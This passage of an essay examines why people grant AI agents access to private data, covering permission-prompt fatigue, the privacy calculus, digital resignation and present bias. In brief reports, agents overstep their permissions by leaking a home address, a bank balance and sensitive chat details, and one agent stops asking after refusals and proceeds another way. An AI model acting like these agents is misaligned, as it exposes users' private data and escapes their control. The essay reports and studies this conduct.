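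Habituation or fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, though people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. But fatigue can't be the main reason people approved the dangerous command, because about 83% did so even early on. Perhaps they didn't read the command or didn't recognise the danger. They may also have cared less because the computer and the project weren't theirs. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the study, as it was replacing prompts with an automated check. Simon Willison accepts on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the automated check would still miss 11% of such commands.

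Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants the same decision made for them in future. That seems right, because someone who approves a prompt at the end of a long afternoon may only want to finish the task. Software that learns from such clicks would treat a tired person's approval as standing permission. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one practitioner turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

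### Have experienced users learned what is safe?

People may also approve more for the good reason that they have learned what their agent does well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

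The rise in interruptions is good evidence that experienced users haven't stopped watching their agents. But some of the change may come from which users stay. Someone whose agent deleted a week's work in their tenth session may never reach their 750th. Users also learn from hundreds of harmless requests that the next one is probably harmless. They are right, but this belief makes the rare harmful request easier to miss.

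People also have to find out about mistakes to learn from them. In coding they often do, and users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell. In 8%, the affected user never noticed, and these cases typically involved leaked passwords or other credentials. An email agent that mentions a diagnosis to the wrong person may produce no error message and no complaint, so its user could approve such messages for years without learning anything. I find the argument from experience fairly convincing for routine programming and much less so for privacy.

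### Programmers and everyone else

Much of the evidence on real use comes from programmers because they use agents most. The Decoder reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment sees far fewer permission prompts and has less reason to tire of them.

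The prompts also differ in how easy they are to judge. A programmer may have to approve a line such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. "Send this email to your landlord?" is easier to judge, especially when the email is on the screen. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do reject requests that describe what is about to happen in terms they care about.

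The exact approval rates for code probably don't carry over to email, because programmers understand more of what their agents do and often keep earlier versions of their files, while a private email can't be taken back once someone has read it. But the failure to notice problems may well carry over. The participants in the group-chat experiment weren't recruited as programmers, and they had readable messages and hardly any prompts, yet over a third of those with a full-access agent missed a leak.

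### Has anyone shown a privacy paradox for AI agents?

None of these studies recorded both a person's specific preferences and the permissions that person actually gave. Anthropic's logs contain approvals but omit what users wanted kept private, while Guo and colleagues recorded detailed preferences but did not observe any real sharing.

Salerno and colleagues asked the same practitioners about their limits and their habits, but both answers are self-reported. The 58.9% who said they would never grant access to email and the 20.6% who said they approve by default may be entirely different people. Even someone in both groups might use an agent that never requests access to their email.

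The group-chat experiment comes closest to showing that people knowingly act against their preferences, because participants marked specific facts as sensitive before the agent disclosed them. But the researchers decided how much access each agent had and measured whether people noticed the leak. Someone who fails to notice a disclosure hasn't chosen to allow it. The experiment is therefore evidence only that oversight can fail, which matters a great deal for consent.

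So the privacy paradox for AI agents is still mostly inferred from older settings. The method that Norberg, Horne and Horne used in 2007 would suit agents. Researchers could ask people which accounts an agent may read, wait a few weeks, offer them a working agent, and log which accounts they connect. They would also need to check that people understood what access they were granting to each account, since someone who connects a mailbox they had ruled out may only have misread the screen.

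## Do users knowingly trade privacy for usefulness?

Someone who worries about privacy and still connects a mailbox to an AI agent may think the agent is worth it. Researchers call this explanation the privacy calculus, in which people disclose information when they expect the benefits to outweigh the loss of privacy. If that is right, there is no paradox, because a person can care about privacy and still give some of it up to save time.

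The privacy calculus predicts that people disclose more when they expect more benefit and less when they expect more harm. This can be true even if people know very little, because someone who badly underestimates a risk still acts on the estimate. Evidence for the prediction therefore doesn't show that users knowingly trade privacy for usefulness.

### The rule and its three quantities

Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe wrote about a "calculus of behavior" in 1977. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 studies of the privacy calculus, explains that in Laufer and Wolfe's account, the downsides of sharing information come later. People can't be sure how well they will be able to manage the information in the future, or how society and technology will have changed by then.

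Culnan and Armstrong (1999), in *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*, report that customers were more willing to disclose information to companies in return for better service and when they trusted the company to handle their data fairly. Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, tested a fuller model on 369 people. Privacy concerns made them less willing to give the details required for an online purchase, but trust in the internet and personal interest in it could together outweigh the perceived risk.

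Dinev and Hart counted only people's beliefs about risk and their privacy concerns as the downsides of giving up privacy, and most later researchers did the same. This made the theory easier to test with a questionnaire but left out Laufer and Wolfe's point that the world changes, which matters more for an agent that has read a whole mailbox than for one online purchase.

In its simplest form, the rule is to disclose when

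B > p × L

- B is the benefit of disclosing over some period, such as a year, in money.
- p is the probability that disclosing leads to harm in that period. Only the added probability counts, so a risk the person would run anyway stays out of the sum.
- L is the size of the harm if it happens, measured as the amount of money that would make up for it.

In an invented example, a woman saves three hours a month by connecting her mailbox to an agent. She values an hour at 20 dollars, so the benefit, B, is 720 dollars a year. If the possible harm would cost her 2,000 dollars, refusing is the better choice only if the yearly chance of harm is above 36%. Hardly anyone would put the risk that high, so she connects. If the harm would instead cost her 20,000 dollars, perhaps because the agent forwards the wrong thread and she loses her job, the threshold drops to 3.6%.

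Now suppose that the yearly chance of harm is 10% and she doesn't know which of the two harms she faces. The expected cost is either 200 dollars, in which case she should connect, or 2,000 dollars, in which case she shouldn't. A decision theorist would tell her to put odds on the two cases and refuse if the chance of the more expensive harm is above about 29%. But she has no better idea of that chance than of which harm she faces, and in practice she wouldn't know the 10% either. She can pick figures that produce an answer, but she doesn't know enough to calculate one. Cofone calls this kind of ignorance structural uncertainty and bases a rival explanation on it.

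Putting everything in dollars also makes the example simpler than real decisions. Peng and colleagues point out that the harms and benefits of giving up privacy often have no common scale. Someone posting a photo can compare the friends they might make with the embarrassment they might suffer, but comparing a tidy inbox with a company's misuse of old emails is much harder.

### Do expected benefits and risks predict what people do?

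Perceived costs had a statistically significant link with disclosure in 95 of the 119 studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed. Of the 24 that found no significant link, two-thirds measured costs that didn't match the kind of disclosure they measured, as a study would if it asked about companies misusing data and then measured how much people told their friends. Only about a quarter of the 95 had this mismatch, so it probably explains some of the 24 results. Trust had a positive link to disclosure in 19 of the 22 studies that included it.

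This is decent support for the prediction, but a count of significant results doesn't show how strong the links were. Most of the studies (71) also measured what people intended or were willing to disclose, and people don't always do what they intend.

Recent studies of AI assistants mostly fit the same pattern. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) gave a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults short scenarios about using a chatbot for a health problem. In one, a person with an eating disorder photographs a long letter from their psychologist and has the chatbot summarise it. Participants who saw more benefits were more willing to use the chatbot and to share details such as medical data, while those who saw more risks were less willing.

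*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about agents. It asked 289 American adults who had used AI before to judge nine tasks each from a set of 45, such as booking travel or managing subscriptions. People wanted to hand over more of a task when they expected it to save them money and when they trusted the agent. Privacy concern had no link with how much they wanted to hand over once the analysis took their other answers into account.

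The study is good evidence that expected benefit matters to users, but poor evidence that privacy doesn't. The other answers included trust, which Peng and colleagues regard as the opposite of privacy concern. Someone who fears that a company will misuse their email will probably also say that they don't trust its agent, so the analysis may attribute the whole effect of privacy concern to trust.

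A larger benefit can also make people less willing to share information. *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus*, a study of purchases from an unfamiliar online seller, found that offering money could reduce disclosure when the information had little to do with the purchase. This may still fit the rule, even though raising B alone should never make anyone refuse. The payment may also raise the customer's estimate of p, since a shop that pays for a date of birth presumably has some use for it.

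None of these results shows that people weighed the benefits against the risks. A person who enjoys using a chatbot may rate its benefits high and its risks low because they enjoy it, which would produce the same questionnaire answers that the privacy calculus predicts. Knijnenburg, Raybourn and colleagues (2017), in *Death to the Privacy Calculus?*, note that many researchers have found privacy decisions to be "anything but calculated".

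### The price of privacy at a shopping mall

If people have a settled price for their privacy, that price shouldn't depend on how they are asked. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested this at a mall near Pittsburgh. Over three weekend days, research assistants offered women entering two clothes shops a gift card for filling in a short survey about spending. The survey was a decoy, and 349 women took part.

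One card was worth 10 dollars and kept the shopper anonymous, while the other was worth 12 dollars and linked her name to whatever she bought with it. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, which was within arm's reach. Others read a description of both cards and chose one.

| How the choice began | Shoppers | Ended with the anonymous card |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the anonymous $10 card | 71 | 52.1% |
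| Holding neither, $10 card described first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Holding neither, $12 card described first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Holding the named $12 card | 62 | 9.7% |

All these shoppers could end up with either of the same two cards. A woman holding the anonymous card was in effect deciding whether to sell her purchase data for two dollars, while a woman holding the named card was deciding whether to pay two dollars to protect hers. The order in which the cards were described may also have mattered, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A fifth group chose between an anonymous card worth 12 dollars and a named one worth 10, and 95.7% took the anonymous card, so people were evidently attentive.

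To turn the choices into prices, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that anonymity was worth $2 to everyone who chose it and nothing to everyone else. On that assumption, people would on average require $1.04 to give up privacy and pay $0.19 to keep it, a ratio of 5.47. They cite an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary goods.

The figure of 5.47 is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest, because each shopper counts as either two dollars or zero, which makes it little more than one percentage divided by another. Cofone's statement that the gap is larger than for any other goods is also too strong, because 2.92 is an average and some goods must be above it. But the fall from 52% to 10% doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

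The percentages also suggest roughly how many shoppers had a settled preference. About 10% chose anonymity even when they had to pay for it, and about 48% took the extra money even when they started out anonymous. Assuming no shoppers wanted whichever card they weren't holding, about 58% would have made the same choice from either starting point, and the other 42% would have kept whichever card they were given. Most shoppers therefore behaved as the privacy calculus requires, at least with two dollars at stake, but a large minority didn't.

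Their reasons are also a problem for the formula. Women who chose the anonymous card said things like "Didn't want to be linked", and only one mentioned safety. They seem to have objected to being tracked in itself, even if nothing bad ever came of it. The formula leaves that objection out unless someone adds a separate term for it. Those who took the named card mostly mentioned the money, though some said they didn't mind who knew what they bought. They may well have meant it, since all eight purchases recorded at the lingerie shop Victoria's Secret were made with named cards.

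These women had read which card would carry their name, so they made the trade knowingly. But the experiment casts doubt on whether such a choice reveals a stable value that the person places on privacy. Designers have used the privacy calculus in machine-learning tools for privacy, and Knijnenburg and colleagues discuss the ethics of doing so. If a program used one of these choices to estimate how much a shopper values privacy, its estimate would partly reflect which card she had been handed.

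### Why an agent makes the sum harder

The privacy choice at the mall was unusually simple, with one kind of data and a fixed price. Connecting an agent is a more complicated choice. The user benefits the same afternoon, when the inbox is clear, while the harm may come years later or never. This timing encourages people to connect, especially those with present bias, who give immediate benefits more weight than their own longer-term judgement would.

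People also make many decisions at once when they choose whether to use an agent. Acquisti and colleagues observe that most everyday privacy choices are part of a larger purchase, as when a pharmacy loyalty card gives a discount and records what the customer buys. Wheeler and colleagues add that choices about agents also depend on how competent people think the agent is and how much they value doing the task themselves. In their survey, people who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. Someone who won't let an agent write to their mother may therefore have reasons unrelated to privacy.

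The agent's powers are also bundled. In the invented example, suppose that reading and drafting save the woman two and a half hours a month, and that letting the agent send messages by itself saves another half hour. Sending is then worth 120 dollars a year. If the harm would cost 2,000 dollars, she should allow sending only if it adds less than six percentage points to the yearly chance of harm. If the product offers her everything or nothing, she weighs the combined value of 720 dollars a year against the total risk and may never notice that one of the powers isn't worth its risk.

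Other risks come from combining accounts. A calendar shows a clinic appointment every Thursday, a bank account shows payments to a pharmacy, and in an email the user asks about sick leave. None of these reveals much alone, but together they suggest an illness that the user may have told nobody about. Kraishan (2026) notes in *The AI Invisibility Effect* that people may be comfortable sharing information but uncomfortable with what an AI system can infer from it. The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of accounts. A user who connects five accounts makes five decisions but creates ten pairs of accounts. Shane Mac's bank balance reached his colleagues through a pair of connected accounts.

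People may weigh usefulness against only the privacy risks they can see. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), workshop participants were willing to share some personal information in return for support that suited them and their culture, though they had strong privacy concerns. The researchers concluded that the participants' idea of privacy was limited when it came to AI, so they may not have considered many of the risks.

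Kraishan's main finding seems to point the same way. Only 11.9% of 1.48 million app reviews mentioned AI, although 47.4% of the apps had AI features. Kraishan infers that AI often goes unnoticed. That is possible, but people review what pleased or annoyed them, and many reviewers may have noticed the AI and had nothing to say about it.

Granting access to an account once also permits uses that nobody has thought of yet. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* argues that privacy research has missed much of the cost of later resale by concentrating on who gets access to data. Even without resale, the risk can last longer than the benefit. Suppose the woman disconnects her mailbox after one year, but copies of her emails remain on a company's computers for a total of ten years. She gets 720 dollars of benefit and faces ten years of risk. If the harm would cost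 20,000 dollars, the deal stops being worthwhile at a yearly chance of harm of about 0.36%, down from 3.6%.

### Does a rough calculation deserve respect?

A defender of the privacy calculus can accept nearly all of this. People choose jobs and spouses without being able to calculate whether they will come out ahead, and nobody thinks they should lose the right to choose. If consent required an accurate estimate of p and L, hardly any consent would count. The woman with the mailbox knows what her evenings are worth, has a general idea that something could go wrong, and would rather have the evenings. Officials who overruled her would cost her 720 dollars a year, and they may know no more about L than she does.

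Economists have long made this argument. Cofone quotes George Stigler, who wrote in 1980 that "in voluntary transactions there is no reason to interfere to protect one party". Stigler added that this applies only under the usual conditions of competition. Companies can hardly compete on privacy if customers can't compare their terms, and early users of Grok Bot couldn't read some of them. Stigler's reasoning would therefore support rules that make companies publish clear terms.

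The argument is a strong reason to let people connect their mailboxes, but a much weaker reason to conclude that they don't value privacy. A shopper who took the named card is entitled to her 12 dollars, even if she would have kept the anonymous card had she been given that one first. But because the starting card changed so many choices, Acquisti and colleagues argue that the case against privacy regulation can't rest on what people give away. A University of Sydney article on Nora Draper's work describes how advertisers and retailers use disclosure to make that case, presenting it as an informed consumer's strategic decision.

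It would have been patronising to stop Matt Robb from trying out an agent on a cheap keyboard. But his "always allow" shouldn't be treated as a considered decision about his home address, because he never weighed that decision, even roughly. He also couldn't accept risks on behalf of Usman, who made the trip.

The officials' ignorance is a stronger argument for the defence. But unlike a single user, a regulator could estimate the probability of harm, p, by counting how often harm follows across a million connected mailboxes.

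A person who believes that companies already have all their data will set p close to zero, because p is only the *added* risk. Under the rule, they should then connect the mailbox for almost any benefit. Their approval looks exactly like a good bargain, although they may have wanted privacy and concluded that refusing would no longer give them any.

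## Have users given up on controlling their data?

According to the digital resignation explanation, people want control over their data but stop trying to get it because they believe they can't. Like the privacy calculus, this removes the paradox, but the two differ on why a shopper would give a supermarket her data for a discount. Under the privacy calculus, she thinks she got a good deal. Under digital resignation, she thinks it is a bad deal but takes the discount because she expects the supermarket to get her data anyway.

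### Two statements in a telephone survey

Turow, Hennessy and Draper proposed this explanation in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), which reports a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Marketers had long said that people think it fair to give up their data for discounts and better service. Interviewers described three such exchanges, including free Wi-Fi from a shop that monitors what customers do online. Only 4% of respondents accepted all three, and 21% leaned towards acceptance when the researchers averaged their answers. Yet 43% said they would let their usual supermarket collect information about all their grocery purchases in return for discounts.

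To measure resignation, the interviewers mixed two statements in with others. Of the respondents, 84% agreed with "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", and 65% agreed that they had "come to accept" having little control over it. Turow and colleagues counted the 58% who agreed with both as resigned.

*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 2,014 adults, found that the figure had risen to 74% by 2022. Some of the rise may come from changes in method. Nearly everyone answered the later survey online, and the report words the second statement, about having little control, both as "come to accept" and as the weaker "come to believe".

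Nearly everybody wants control, so the measure mostly identifies people who feel they have little of it. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% of respondents would still have agreed with both in 2015, and about 72% in 2022. Agreeing with both also doesn't mean that someone has stopped trying to protect their data. In 2022, only 46% agreed that trying makes no difference, so at least 28% of respondents counted as resigned without agreeing that effort is pointless.

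The 2015 survey also tested respondents on 13 true-or-false statements about marketing practices and the law. Those who knew more were more likely to be resigned, perhaps because they had learned how much companies may legally do. Many academics had argued instead that people give up data because they don't understand what happens to it. The 2022 survey, which used a different test, gives much weaker support for a link between knowledge and resignation. Its figures imply that 77% of those who passed were resigned, compared with 74% of those who failed. Resignation varied more by education, from 70% among people with a high school education or less to 84% among those who had studied beyond a bachelor's degree.

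### What companies do to encourage it

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, call resignation a rational response to the way companies watch consumers. They argue that routine company practices encourage it. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, list three of the practices they describe:

- obfuscation, through complicated policies
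- offers of superficial control, which divert people's attention
- "seductive surveillance", which emphasises the conveniences people get in return.

People do misunderstand privacy policies. In the 2022 survey, 56% didn't know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, also quotes complaints about privacy controls that seem ineffective. One user said their privacy settings reverted after every major update. Another said they had to supply screenshots showing that a company's models had their personal information to opt out of AI training. These are individual complaints, and the users may have misread what happened.

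*Privy* (2026), a study of software that helps people exercise their privacy rights, provides better evidence. Participants who struggled alone often completed the same tasks with targeted help. They already had the rights, so the effort of using them was a large part of what had stopped them. Companies may create this difficulty without meaning to discourage anyone, since a company's settings may be complicated simply because it has many products.

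Besides company practices, hacks and government surveillance may also make people feel helpless. In German discussion groups held in 2014, one participant felt it was too late to take back their data after reading that PayPal had been hacked. The groups also met a year after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence. A company with short privacy policies and privacy controls that work could still have customers who had given up because of a data breach at another company.

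### Resignation, cynicism, fatigue and indifference

In *Privacy Cynicism*, Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) used those German groups to develop a related idea, which they define as an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust that makes protecting one's privacy seem futile. This cynicism helps people cope with wanting to use an online service they distrust, because they can tell themselves that nothing they do would help and so not feel inconsistent. One participant said that avoiding a digital footprint would mean becoming "some kind of dropout living in the mountains".

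Privacy fatigue, a concept from Choi, Park and Jung (2018), is exhaustion with managing privacy after too many decisions, breaches and complicated controls. In a later chapter also called *Privacy Cynicism*, Ranzini, Lutz and Hoffmann treat fatigue as close to cynicism but distinct from it. Approval fatigue with permission prompts is a narrower form of the same exhaustion.

Suppose four people leave on a setting that lets a company train AI models on their conversations:

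- An indifferent person doesn't mind the training.
- A fatigued person does mind and believes the switch would work, but can't face another settings menu.
- A resigned person wants the training to stop but expects the company to get the data some other way.
- A cynical person also distrusts the company's motives, and uses the futility of resisting as a reason to stop worrying.

Moving the switch to the front page would help the fatigued person, but it would do little for the resigned person unless they came to believe that the switch worked.

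In practice the attitudes overlap, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat resignation as one part of cynicism. Indifference is the easiest to distinguish, because an indifferent person doesn't want the control that a resigned person has given up on. It also seems fairly rare. In 2022, 18% of Americans agreed that they didn't care what companies learned about them online.

### Ten years with the same users

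*From Neglect to Resignation* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 31 smartphone users in China in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023, whereas most surveys question people only once. Of the 25 who completed all four rounds, 20 went through the same three stages. At first they treated permissions as something an app needed to work. Then targeted advertisements and repeated recommendations made them notice the tracking, and they began turning off permissions or keeping separate accounts. Finally they realised that AI systems could combine ordinary traces of their activity to draw conclusions about who they were, and most of them largely stopped resisting.

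One participant who left before the last round later told the researchers that trying hard to avoid leaks a few years earlier "did not seem to have much effect". As the theory predicts, the person tried, saw no result and lost the motivation to continue.

No single label fits the other five. Three kept protecting themselves. One of them was fatigued but not resigned, and described being close to collapse from turning permissions off and on every day. A fourth had considered the problem unbeatable since 2014. The fifth had never cared about privacy, but found clients through online platforms and said that the work required exposure and left no room to worry. Apparent indifference may sometimes come from depending on a service.

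This study is the strongest evidence that resignation can develop from experience, though the group was small and the researchers recruited it partly through their own social networks. Meng and colleagues warn that resignation may be more intense in China, where a few apps combine messaging, payment, transport and identity checks. The interviews ended in 2023, before agents such as Muse and dots appeared.

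### Resignation towards AI

Some recent studies of AI find the same attitude. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) lists resignation as one of four attitudes in discussions of AI in healthcare, alongside exploration, caution and scepticism. Resigned commenters called the spread of AI inevitable. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) reports resignation among users of AI companions, but its example is a person who says "I don't really care too much" because their data probably won't matter in the long run. That sounds more like indifference, and counting indifference as resignation makes resignation look more common than it is.

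Other users haven't given up. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that respondents were unwilling to let chatbots access their email, search history or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. People who thought their email was already beyond protection would have little reason to refuse. However, this was a survey question, and respondents weren't being offered a working agent.

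There is also some evidence that people act on such preferences. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), three of 21 participants had cut back on or quit some AI tools because they were unsure about security and privacy. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, several participants chose Anthropic's Claude over ChatGPT because of its stated privacy protections at the time. Both studies are small, but people who compare providers on privacy still think the choice matters.

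### Do resigned people give away more?

The 2015 survey suggests that resignation doesn't explain why people disclose their data. Resigned people were no more likely than others to accept various supermarket discounts in exchange for data (a correlation of −0.01). Accepting the discounts was correlated with believing that such tradeoffs are fair (0.56).

Turow and colleagues emphasise that 57% of the people who took the basic discount were resigned, while only 32% supported tradeoffs. But 58% of all respondents were resigned, so people who took the discount were no more likely to be resigned than respondents overall. In its press release *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center said that most Americans disclose data for discounts "because they believe that marketers will harvest the data anyway". But only about a quarter of the sample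 was both resigned and willing to take the discount.

We can use the published percentages to calculate how people who were resigned compared with everyone else in each survey, but only approximately because the percentages are rounded.

| | Resigned, 2015 | Others, 2015 | Resigned, 2022 | Others, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would take the supermarket discount | 42% | 44% | 51% | 34% |
| Believe that what companies know can hurt them | 71% | 74% | 84% | 69% |

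In 2015, resigned people neither disclosed more nor expected more harm. In 2022 they did both, and the 17-point difference in taking the discount is what the theory predicts, but it is only a correlation. People who shop online a lot may feel they have less control and also like discounts more. Giving away data could also cause resignation, since someone who has done it for years may find it comforting to believe that refusing would have been useless. That would fit well with Hoffmann and colleagues' account of cynicism as a coping mechanism.

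Two other results from 2015 count against resignation as the main cause. First, acceptance of the discount fell from 43% to 33% when interviewers said the supermarket would work out whether the shopper tended to buy low-fat food, and to 21% when they said it would infer the family's health. People who had given up would have had no reason to change their answer. Second, better-informed people were willing to trade more kinds of data, but willingness rose more steeply with knowledge among those who weren't resigned. If resignation were driving well-informed people to disclose, the rise should have been steeper among the resigned.

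The surveys therefore show that many Americans feel powerless over their data, but not that this is why people disclose it. Resignation may affect whether people protect themselves, as it did for Meng and colleagues' participants, more than whether they accept a new offer.

### Why would a resigned person install an agent?

Nobody has to give an AI agent access to their mailbox, and Matt Robb tried Muse only out of curiosity. Resignation can explain why someone stops fighting a service they already depend on, but not why they would seek out another company to share data with.

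Users who have already lost control of their data may see little point in refusing further access. If the woman whose agent would save her $720 a year thinks connecting it would leave her with a 10% yearly chance of a $20,000 loss, the expected cost is $2,000 a year, and she should refuse. But if she believes her data are already so widely spread that she would face a 7% chance anyway, connecting the agent adds only three percentage points, or $600 a year, and she should accept.

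This answers the objection but gives resignation a smaller role. She connects the assistant because it saves her time, and resignation removes her reason not to. The explanation now depends on the privacy calculus, which it was supposed to replace.

Cars with automated driving features are another optional product on which to test this reply. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American drivers who used them, and only three had privacy concerns specific to their cars. Many compared the data collection to what phones and websites already do. One had shopped online since 1995 and said that "all my information is out there somewhere". Tesla drivers could get the most advanced features only by accepting a camera inside the car. One privacy researcher freely chose those features and accepted the camera, although she was "not super happy" about it.

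Perry and Ammari interpret the drivers' general lack of concern as resignation. That fits the privacy researcher, but another driver said that the benefits outweighed the negatives "by far", which is what the privacy calculus predicts. A third didn't care because he did nothing he would mind seeing in the Washington Post. Perry and Ammari suggest that talking about benefits may itself be a way of coping with powerlessness. It may be, but if praise for a product counts as resignation, it is hard to see how a contented user could show that they weren't resigned. They acknowledge that some drivers may have made an informed choice.

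The belief that refusal is pointless can also be wrong. Old data go out of date, and a mailbox keeps receiving new messages. New data can also make old data more revealing, so the next disclosure may do more damage than the last. Most importantly, an agent takes actions as well as reading data. Meta already had Robb's home address, and the trouble began when Muse sent it to a buyer. Even people who think companies know everything about them have good reason to stop an agent from sending messages in their name.

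### When refusing has a price

The objection that people adopt these tools voluntarily is weaker at work. Recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) often first described using generative AI as a personal choice, but many were reacting to the fact that it seemed to be everywhere in their field. One reported a push to include AI use in annual objectives. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes people who used language models under pressure from workloads, evaluation criteria and the tools' widespread use. Most of the participants who spoke English as a foreign language felt strong pressure to match their peers' English. One participant was ashamed of using the tools and hid it.

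These people were mostly using AI tools to write or summarise, which requires much less access than an agent in a mailbox. But the pressure could easily extend to agents. Most larger organisations' workspaces include OpenAI's dots by default, so an employee may have access to the agent without having chosen it. They don't have to use it just because it's available, but they might need to in order to meet a manager's targets.

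An employee who connects an agent for fear of falling behind isn't necessarily resigned to losing control of their data. They may believe that refusing would protect it but be unable to risk refusing. This matters for consent because evidence that refusal works might change a resigned user's mind, but the employee would also need assurance that refusing wouldn't damage their career.

There is much less evidence that operating systems make agents hard to avoid. Muse, for example, was an app that people chose to download. Bundling is a more immediate concern. One user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* complained that getting an email feature meant giving the provider access to all their emails to train language models. If ordinary email features increasingly come with an agent, users will have less choice about whether to use one.

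Even people who are free to refuse may not know whether refusing helps. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 121 participants (34.2%) doubted that a chatbot's privacy controls would work as promised, and one wondered whether deleted data would really be gone. People who never connect their mailbox at least know that the agent can't read it through a connector. Those who do connect it can later switch off training or delete a conversation, but they can't tell from the screen whether a copy remains on the company's computers.

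## Could uncertainty or impatience explain the gap better?

In both the privacy calculus and digital resignation, someone who connects an agent has already decided either that the deal is good or that refusing is pointless. Present bias and structural uncertainty could explain the choice without such a settled judgement. Present bias, the tendency to favour immediate rewards over later ones, can lead people to connect a mailbox they had meant to keep private. Structural uncertainty arises when the way companies organise their data practices keeps people from knowing how their data will be used or how likely harm is, so they have no firm judgement to act on.

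### Good intentions that never fall due

*Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* (Acquisti, 2004) applied a standard economic model of present bias to privacy. In the model, a person multiplies the value of everything that happens after today by a number β between 0 and 1. Suppose protecting their privacy costs c and prevents an expected harm h later.

- While both are still in the future, β shrinks them equally, and the person plans to protect themselves if c < h.
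- On the day, the cost is immediate and only the harm shrinks, so they do it only if c < β × h.

Anyone whose cost of protecting themselves lies between β × h and h will plan to do it and then not do it. For example, suppose a woman could spend an evening restricting what an agent may do in her mailbox. The evening is worth 30 dollars to her, the expected harm h is 40 dollars, and her β is ½. A week ahead, she discounts both amounts by half, compares 15 dollars with 20, and plans to do it. When the evening comes, she discounts only the harm, compares 30 dollars with 20, and watches television instead. If a pollster had called during the week, she would have said truthfully that she cared about her privacy and meant to protect it.

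The same weighting makes people disclose too early. In one of Acquisti's invented examples, a shopper can join a loyalty scheme in any of the first three of four periods. She gets a discount of 2 when she joins and loses 1 in every later period, because the shop uses her data to charge her more. Without present bias, she would join in the third period and gain 1 overall. With a β of ½, joining immediately looks as good to her as waiting until the third period, but she would lose 1 overall.

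People who know they are impatient do somewhat better. In another example, protection costs 5 in the first period, 6 in the second and 8 in the third, while the expected cost of going unprotected rises from 7 to 9 to 15. Someone who doesn't recognise their own impatience puts protection off each time and ends up with the expected cost of 15. Someone who does recognise it foresees this and gets protection in the second period, at a cost of 6. They still don't get it in the first period, when it costs 5, because they count future costs at half and the later 6 feels like 3.

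Everyone in these examples knows the risks, so more information would not help them. But the numbers are made up, and Acquisti warned that uncertainty could confound the analysis. He thought only controlled experiments over time could separate the causes.

### Changing your mind without being impatient

Cofone argues that uncertainty can produce the same apparent inconsistency in a perfectly patient person. He gives the example of a company that offers $100 now or $150 in a year but might go bankrupt first. Suppose the company is equally likely to be sound, in which case it will never fail, or shaky, in which case it has an 80% risk of failing each year. It then has a 60% chance of surviving the year, so the $150 is worth $90 and a sensible person takes the $100 now.

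If the company instead offers $100 in one year or $150 in two, the first offer is worth $60 and the second $78, so the same person prefers to wait. They look impatient about this year and patient about next year because they think a company that survives its first year is probably sound.

The sensible person and someone with present bias choose differently once the year has passed. If the company is still in business, the sensible person now values the $150 at $130 and waits for it as planned. Someone with a β of ½ would also have planned to wait, but changes their mind and takes the $100 when it is available.

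Cofone's argument is less convincing for privacy, where the uncertain outcome is a harm rather than a payment. He suggests that people give a vague, distant harm little weight compared with the nuisance of reading a policy or changing a setting, and that they may reason that if nothing bad has happened yet, perhaps nothing will. This is plausible, but unknown odds could just as easily be worse than they look as better, and someone who can't rule out a disaster has a reason to be careful. Someone who wants to keep their options open has a particular reason to refuse, because they can connect a mailbox later but can't undo a company's having read it. Uncertainty therefore explains why people's choices are unstable better than it explains why they lean towards disclosure.

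Cofone also observes that dieters make resolutions and feel bad about breaking them, but users of social networks don't usually promise themselves to stop sharing and then fail. When they complain, they are surprised by what a company did with their data. This gives some support to the uncertainty explanation, though Cofone presents it as casual observation, and people can't regret a disclosure they never find out about.

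### Binding yourself or keeping your options open

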